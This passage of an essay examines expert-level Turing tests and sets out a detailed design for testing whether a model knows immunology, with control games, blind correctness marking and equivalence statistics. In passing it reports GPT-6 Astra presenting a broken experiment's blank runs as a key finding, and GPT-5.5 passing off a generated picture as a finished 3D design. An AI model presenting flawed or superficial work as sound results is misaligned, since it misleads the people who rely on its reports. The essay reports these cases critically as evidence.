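Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as planning useful experiments and interpreting the results. Newer models haven't reached the standard either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

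These results are less damning than they sound. Before the October results, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test drops tasks as models master them, most of the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The pass mark is also very strict. If a task has 20 requirements and a worker has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, the worker will meet all 20 only 54% of the time. Human employees can also ask a colleague for comments before they finish, so it would help to know how a new employee would score with one attempt and no feedback.

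Still, some of the failures were basic. In a pilot experiment that tested other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, when a competent researcher would have seen that the experiment was broken.

### Why the three questions give different answers

Nobody asked the law professors which answers came from a machine. If someone had, a professor could have picked the better answer as the machine's each time and been right in about 75% of the comparisons between a colleague and a model. By the rough conversion given earlier, the Dennett experts would have been right 81% of the time in a choice between two answers. Both models would fail a Turing test with similar scores, but for different reasons. The experts identified GPT-3's answers because they were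 less like Dennett's, while the professors would have identified Gemini's because they were better than their colleagues'. Feigenbaum had worried that a machine far more brilliant than any Academy member would be recognizable as a machine, but in contract law a model would be recognizable even if it were only better than a professor in a hurry.

For the same reason, a high detection rate alone is no evidence of how competent a model is. A low rate isn't much more informative, since a model might go undetected because it reasons like a specialist or because it makes the same careless mistakes as one.

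Asking which answer is better avoids this problem, but judges can only mark down the faults they notice, and a fluent answer makes faults harder to notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked 13 scientists to assess a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. Some of their corrections depended on knowing the work that well. When assessing an answer about the trial runs of a microphone array, the system's developer noticed only that it lacked detail, but the scientist also noticed that it confused the order of the tests.

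Without help, the scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers but were more likely to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave ten of them a structured list of 20 kinds of error to look for, and some found these problems only then. The study had too few scientists to estimate how often this happens, and a list may also encourage people to report trivial faults. But if scientists can miss errors in answers about their own papers, a law professor who spends about 45 seconds on a pair of answers can miss errors too. So the low rate at which the professors flagged the models' answers as harmful is best read as the rate of harm they noticed.

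People also find flaws in longer pieces of work when they try to use them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article about the results. The researcher thought the article looked fine on the surface, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a task in which GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and delivered an attractive picture of the room. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge who saw only the picture might well have preferred it to a human designer's.

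GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment has the same structure. It was true that 22% of runs gave no answer, and in a written summary that figure would have looked like a result. Someone had to examine how Astra ran the experiment to see that the figure was meaningless.

### What a short written answer leaves out

The Dennett, law and clinical comparisons all stopped after one answer. The clinical study also excluded any question that a physician had asked partway through a conversation. But professors teach contract law largely through follow-up questions. After hearing that the swimmers can claim the prize, a professor might ask what would change if the bullhorn had sounded just before they dived in, or if one of them had already spent $3,000 on training. A student who has memorised the rule about revoking offers will often get stuck here. Gemini might have handled such questions very well, but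 the 2,918 comparisons of single answers didn't test this.

A single answer also suits the strengths of a model, which can draw on far more reading than any professor and write 90 clear words in seconds. Professors' advantages may appear only later, such as when they notice that a student's question comes from a misunderstanding two weeks old. Salinas and colleagues accept that their results don't apply to longer tutoring sessions and don't show that students learn more.

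The other omission is the work specialists do. A good answer about contracts is evidence of something like Collins's interactional expertise in physics. Drafting a contract that survives a dispute takes a different ability, and none of the professors had to judge a contract. Epoch's tasks come closer to measuring that kind of ability, but they cover only research and design done at a desk, and the standard is one small organisation's own.

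The gap between test and practice is wider still in medicine. The physicians in the clinical study judged answers on a screen, typically in about two minutes, without seeing the patient or knowing what had prompted the question. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that scores well under those conditions might not score as well during treatment.

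## How to design and score a topic-bound test

A topic-bound test needs expert judges who can ask follow-up questions during the test. Specialists who compare finished answers can't do this, and most of the judges who could weren't specialists. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a language model knows immunology as a practising immunologist does.

### The claim and the comparison humans

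"Knows immunology" is too vague to test, so the organisers write down a narrower claim before they recruit anyone. The claim is that the model can answer new questions about immunology as well as a practising research immunologist in an hour of typed conversation, with the published literature open to everyone. It doesn't cover laboratory work. The model may search the web, since immunologists look things up too. The immunologists can't consult an AI system, and they work in supervised rooms so that the organisers can enforce this.

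The humans compared with the model have to have the level of expertise claimed for it. Feigenbaum's Academy members would be too good, because a model could lose to them and still match an ordinary immunologist. The organisers recruit 70 people with a doctorate in immunology and at least five years of research after it. They pay these immunologists a bonus whenever a judge identifies them correctly, which gives the immunologists the same aim as Turing's player B.

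Under Kurzweil's rules for the bet with Kapor, the judges also shouldn't know the human participants, personally or by reputation. That is hard to guarantee in a small field, so the organisers pair people from different countries and discard any game in which the judge recognises someone.

The testers prompt the model to answer as a practising immunologist, not as a character with an excuse for knowing little. Everyone may say "I don't know", but the question then counts as unanswered.

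### Judges who can tell an immunologist from an outsider

If the judges can't tell the immunologist from the model, the model may be as good as an immunologist, or the judges may be missing a real difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 3,800 people that separated these possibilities. Each judge read pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5, and tried to identify either the person's answer or the AI's.

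A simple statistical program that used features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. Human judges also did better than chance, but their ability to find the AI's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5's answers still differed clearly from people's, but the judges missed much of the difference.

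Drug regulators have a similar problem when a company tries to show that a new drug works as well as an old one, because the two will also look alike if neither worked in that trial. The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term "assay sensitivity" in its guidance on control groups for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. A trial that shows two drugs to be equivalent usually contains no direct evidence that it had this ability. The organisers of the immunology test can get such evidence from a positive control, in which the judges must tell immunologists from well-read outsiders.

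The outsiders should be hard to tell from the experts. Almost anyone can distinguish an immunologist from someone who stopped studying biology at sixteen, so that comparison would show very little. The organisers choose microbiologists and science journalists who have read up on immunology, and let them use the same literature as everyone else.

The candidate judges are also immunologists. Each reads ten pairs of recorded interviews and qualifies by picking the immunologist over the outsider in at least eight. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of qualifying, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. It's better to test this skill than to ask candidates about their experience. In most conditions of their experiment, Zhao and colleagues found no link between how often judges said they used chatbots and how well they did.

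Some people will qualify by luck, and reading an interview is easier than conducting one, so the organisers also hide control games among the real ones. Each of the 70 judges who qualify plays six live games in random order, four with the model and two with an outsider. Every game also includes a practising immunologist, and the judge has to say which participant that is. This question differs from Turing's, but it keeps judges from knowing which games are controls and gives them less reason to look for signs of a machine. Its wording should stay the same throughout, because people in the experiment with GPT-5 scored only 0.27 when they had to find the human's answer instead of the AI's.

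If the judges pick the immunologist in 112 of the 140 control games (80%), they can evidently recognise an outsider's ignorance. If they managed only 75 (54%), a similar score against the model would be uninformative. But a model may make different mistakes from a journalist, so a careful organiser would also run some control games with a small, outdated language model.

*the diligent turing test*, a post about the San Diego experiment, suggests giving judges feedback so that they improve. In the immunology test, feedback would teach judges the model's style, so the organisers withhold all results until the last game ends.

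### New questions, plain answers

The judges make up their own questions, since any published question may have been in the model's training data. A judge might describe a vaccine that gives mice plenty of antibodies against a virus but doesn't stop them catching it, and ask why. One possible answer is that the antibodies attach to the virus without stopping it from entering cells. If the judge then adds that the antibodies do block the virus in a dish, that explanation becomes much less likely, and a good candidate might ask whether the antibodies reach the lining of the nose, where the infection starts. The judge can invent a result for that too. With each new fact, the judge tests whether the candidate can revise an explanation, as Turing's examiner did with the questions about Mr Pickwick and Christmas.

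Some evidence suggests that follow-up questions help judges who know how to use them. Mitropolsky and colleagues had language models question a hidden partner and decide whether it was another copy of themselves or a different model imitating them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate as the judge rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, a much weaker judge that Gemini almost always fooled. The experiments were small and had no human participants.

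Style needs more care because the program that identified GPT-5's answers relied largely on punctuation and typos. The organisers ask for answers of 60 to 120 words and show the model's and the immunologist's answers at the same time, after at least three minutes. A second language model then rewrites both in the same plain style. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a protocol written for the forum LessWrong, recommends using a second model from a different developer. The second model may correct mistakes in immunology, so immunologists should compare some of the edited answers with the originals. To check whether the editing has worked, the organisers can also train a simple program on the edited text and see if it can still separate the model's answers from the immunologists' by punctuation.

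Removing style can make a judge miss most imitations. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that Claude Opus caught Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 games under ordinary instructions, but in only 1 of 25 when they told it to ignore style and questions of identity. Adding an instruction to ask hard questions raised this to 5 of 25. Without that extra instruction, Claude still caught Ministral 8B in 24 of 25 games, but its success against another fairly weak model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 24 of 25 to 7 of 25. Human judges could likewise catch only the most obvious impostors. The control games therefore need the same editing as the games with the model, or they will overstate what the judges can detect.

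### Three separate scores

At the end of each game, the judge says which participant they would rather consult about a problem in their own research. The judge then says which one is the practising immunologist, and why. The preference comes first because a judge who has just decided that one participant is an impostor may judge that participant's answers more harshly.

Immunologists who took no part in the games mark the answers for correctness. They receive a random sample of 450 answers from the model and 450 from the comparison immunologists, and three of them check each answer without knowing who wrote it. They can look things up and use a list of common kinds of error, since scientists tend to overlook fabrications when they read without one. The score for each group is the share of its answers with a serious mistake. The organisers decide in advance how much higher the model's share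 can be than the comparison immunologists', say five percentage points.

The three scores stay separate because, in a combined total, a pleasant manner could offset a wrong explanation of how a vaccine works.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

The Finnish judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* gave 17 correct final verdicts out of 36. That isn't significantly different from chance, so the model met the standard for a pass. But the result is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 63%, so the judges may have been better or worse than guessing at spotting the model.

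Like Feigenbaum's, a pass mark of this kind is easier to reach in a small experiment, so an organiser who wanted the model to pass could stop early. With 36 games, judges have to be right in at least 25 before a standard two-sided test at the 5% level rules out guessing. Judges whose true accuracy is 65% will fall short of 25 in about two experiments out of three, and the model will pass.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual remedy, which comes from drug research. An experiment can't show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is too small to matter. The organisers first choose a margin. In the immunology test it is ten percentage points either side of 50%, so the model counts as indistinguishable if the judges' true accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. The organisers then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an accuracy of 40% or less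 and one to rule out 60% or more. Both must succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to fit between 40% and 60%. The Finnish result doesn't meet this standard, because its 90% interval runs from about 34% to 61%.

The number of games follows from the margin. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy over n independent games is

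√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n

To rule out 60%, the measured accuracy has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below it, and to rule out 40% it has to be at least 1.645 above. That leaves a window around 50% in which both tests succeed. For an 80% chance of landing in the window, with a 10% chance of missing it on each side, the window must extend 1.282 standard errors either way. The ten-point margin therefore has to cover 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors:

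0.10 = 2.927 × 0.5 / √n

n = (2.927 × 0.5 / 0.10)² ≈ 214

The formula for a single proportion published by Zarathu gives the same number. With 214 games, the model passes if the judges are right in 98 to 116 of them.

Halving the margin to five points would quadruple the number of games, to nearly 860. The 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence also assumes that the judges do no better than guessing. If their true accuracy is 53%, which is well inside the margin, organisers would demonstrate equivalence with 214 games only about 65% of the time. Organisers who care only whether accuracy is below 60% can drop the test of whether it is above 40%, and would then need about 155 games.

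A result can be significantly different from chance and still statistically equivalent to it. If judges were right in 54% of 1,000 games, they would almost certainly be doing better than guessing, but by too little to matter under a ten-point margin. The Finnish test fits another outcome Lakens describes, an undetermined result, in which the data rule out neither chance nor a difference larger than the margin.

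### Why one judge's games count for less

The 214 games have to be independent, and repeated games by one judge aren't. One judge may catch the model every time after noticing that it always mentions the same cell type, while another may miss it every time by mistaking confidence for expertise. If each judge is always right or always wrong, a hundred games by one judge provide no more information than a single game.

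Statisticians measure how alike one judge's verdicts are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different judges and 1 if each judge always gives the same verdict. If each judge plays m games, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many games as it would if all the verdicts were independent. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1, which the organisers would have to check in a pilot study.

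| Games per judge | Judges needed | Games in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 214 |
| 2 | 118 | 236 |
| 4 | 70 | 280 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 |

The hypothetical test uses the third row. Extra games soon stop compensating for having fewer judges, and with fewer than 22 judges, no number of games would be enough. Reusing a few comparison immunologists causes the same problem, so a strict calculation would account for them too.

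Researchers often ignore this kind of overlap when they benchmark language models by sampling several answers to each question. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such analyses, correcting for the overlap can more than triple the standard error, which is equivalent to discarding more than eight-ninths of the data.

Suppose the judges pick the immunologist over the model in 146 of their 280 games, or 52%. After the correction for repeated games, the 90% interval runs from about 47% to 58%, so the model has passed the identification part of the test.

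### Reading the scores together

That pass means different things depending on the other two scores. The table assumes that the judges did well in the control games.

| Judges' accuracy against the model | Model's serious mistakes | Judges' preference | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 40% and 60% | About as many as the immunologists' | Neither | The model answers questions about immunology as well as the immunologists do |
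| Between 40% and 60% | Clearly more | Neither | The judges missed the mistakes, and the claim fails |
| Well above 60% | As many or fewer | The model | The model knows the subject, and something other than ignorance gave it away |
| Well above 60% | Clearly more | The immunologist | The claim fails, and the judges' reasons may show where the model is weak |
| Well below 40% | About as many | The model | The model seems more like an immunologist than the immunologists do |
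| Not settled by the data | Any | Any | Only the correctness score is informative until there are more games |

A win rate alone would put the first two results in the same category, although the claim is true in only one of them. It would also count the third as a failure, even though a hospital or a laboratory might gladly use such a model. When the scores conflict, the judgment of whether the model knows the subject should rest on correctness, because the markers had time to check.

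If the judges fail the control games, the organisers should discard the identification score and treat the judges' preference with suspicion. The correctness marks may still be sound, since people other than the judges gave them.

Even the best result applies only to the literature as it stood on the day of the test. Feigenbaum wanted a program to retake the test every two years after passing, to show that it was keeping up with its field. A model that can search the web can find newer work, but it may still rely on a paper that immunologists no longer accept.

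### Two other designs

Forecasters have also tried to define a harder general test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes a test with conversations of at least two hours. The judges and human participants all understand how AI systems fail and do their best to expose the AI. Their expertise is in AI rather than a particular topic. The pass mark is surprisingly low, since the AI passes if half the judges rate it as more human than a fifth of the human participants.

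*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* turns the adversarial idea into a full protocol. The post reports no experiment, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-written text, but much of the design is sensible. At least 30 educated members of the public read answers from panels of four participants. Most panels contain three people and an AI, and for every two of these there is at least one control panel of four people. The judges know only that a panel may include zero to four AIs. The control panels make it possible to measure how often judges mistake people for machines, and whether they are especially likely to accuse the best writer. Judges also rank the answers and rate qualities such as rigour and originality, so quality is scored separately from their guesses about who is an AI.

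For a test of immunology, the protocol has the wrong judges, and they can't ask questions. A small team writes 10 to 15 questions in secret, and the participants answer them without follow-up. The pass rule also repeats the mistake about significance, because the AI passes if judges don't accuse it significantly more often than they accuse people in the control panels. A small or careless experiment therefore makes passing easier. Requiring the difference between the two rates to fall within a margin would fix this.

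Mitropolsky and colleagues' generalised Turing test uses no people, only language models playing against each other. It resembles the immunology test in that a member of a group decides who else belongs. They ran 2,160 games among nine models and combined each model's success as imitator and as judge into one score. The top three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also the top three on an independent index of benchmark results. The two rankings were much the same, which is striking because nobody had supplied any questions for the games.

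This doesn't show that the games measured knowledge. Judges asked about subjects such as science, logic or coding in 63% of conversations, but in 89% they looked for a model's characteristic style or asked about its identity. A model that does well on benchmarks may simply be good at mimicry too. Each pair of models played only 50 to 80 games, too few to show that two models were equivalent to within ten points.

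The real thing has to appear among the hidden participants, because a judge that calls nearly everyone an impostor will catch most imitations. As a judge, GPT-5.4 caught 75 of 78 imitations by Gemini and Claude Opus, but it also rejected 32 of 39 real copies of itself. Turing worried in 1952 that jurors would judge this way.

### Cost and scarce experts

The immunology test is expensive. Each of its 420 games takes an hour and needs two immunologists, plus an outsider in the control games. Marking 900 answers three times, at five minutes per marking, takes another 225 hours. The total is about 1,065 hours of immunologists' time, or $160,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, excluding recruitment. Kurzweil and Kapor's design uses time less efficiently for this purpose, since a session of three trials takes 72 hours of interviews and produces only nine verdicts on the computer.

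Organisers can save money by starting with a written exam and stopping there if the model does badly. They could also let each immunologist play both parts, as in the Finnish test, whose software is free to use, but someone who has just read the model's answers may start to write differently. Paying for the full test seems reasonable for a model that thousands of patients or researchers will consult, but not for a routine check on every new version.

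Some subjects have too few specialists to supply enough judges. With ten judges, the organisers could widen the margin to 20 points, which requires about 54 independent games, or 11 games per judge at the same correlation. But this would make the claim of indistinguishability much weaker, because a model that specialists could identify 65% of the time would pass. Recruiting judges from neighbouring fields is risky, because physicists from other fields could hardly tell Collins's answers from an expert's.

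Language-model judges are plentiful, but they agreed only partly with physicians about which medical answers were best. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was far better than people at recognising its own answers, scoring about 2, but it relied on punctuation, redundancy and typos. It is therefore useful for checking whether the editing has removed the differences in style, but this result doesn't show that it could judge answers about immunology.

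### Disagreement among the judges

Disagreements among immunologists can help a weak model. If judges have different ideas of what a good answer looks like, their verdicts will vary and their accuracy will fall towards 50%. The control games would reveal this problem, because judges who disagreed that much would also fail to recognise the outsiders.

Disagreement affects the correctness marks differently. If the markers find a serious mistake in 10% of the immunologists' answers, some of those "mistakes" will be differences of opinion. The organisers should therefore compare the model with that 10% rate, not with a perfect score. Marking both sets of answers blind holds them to the same standard, provided that the markers don't generally dislike one side's opinions. When the markers split two to one, the organisers should report the split as well as the majority verdict.

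### Grading the answers directly

A more basic objection is that imitation is unnecessary, because an immunologist who can tell whether an answer is right has no reason to ask who wrote it. Many questions in immunology have answers that anyone can look up, and for those a marked exam costs less to run and gives a clearer result than any Turing test.

One recent experiment suggests that imitation carries more information about correctness than this objection implies. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to be mistaken for a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The small model answered questions in mathematics, programming, database queries and common sense. The stronger model estimated the probability that it had written each answer, and the small model's reward depended on that estimate. Nobody gave the small model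 the correct answers, but its accuracy on new questions rose by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the subject.

The reward depended much more on whether an answer was right than on how it was laid out. On common sense and database queries, this training worked better than rewarding correct answers directly, because a nearly correct answer still received some reward.

But the method worked because the stronger model was much better at the tasks, so resembling it meant improving. A model that already knows more immunology than the comparison humans would have to get worse to resemble them. The researchers also had to grade answers directly to find out whether their model had learned anything. When answers can be checked, organisers should therefore grade them for correctness and give that score more weight than the identification score.

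Having practising immunologists take the exam is useful even when the test involves no imitation, because a model's mark of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing what they would get. The identification game is worth keeping for questions with no agreed answer, such as which experiment to run next. It can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in the exam, because a judge trying to identify the model will follow up anything that seems slightly off, while an examiner writes questions about known difficulties. If several judges caught the model because it never doubted a published result, the organisers could test for that directly in the next exam.
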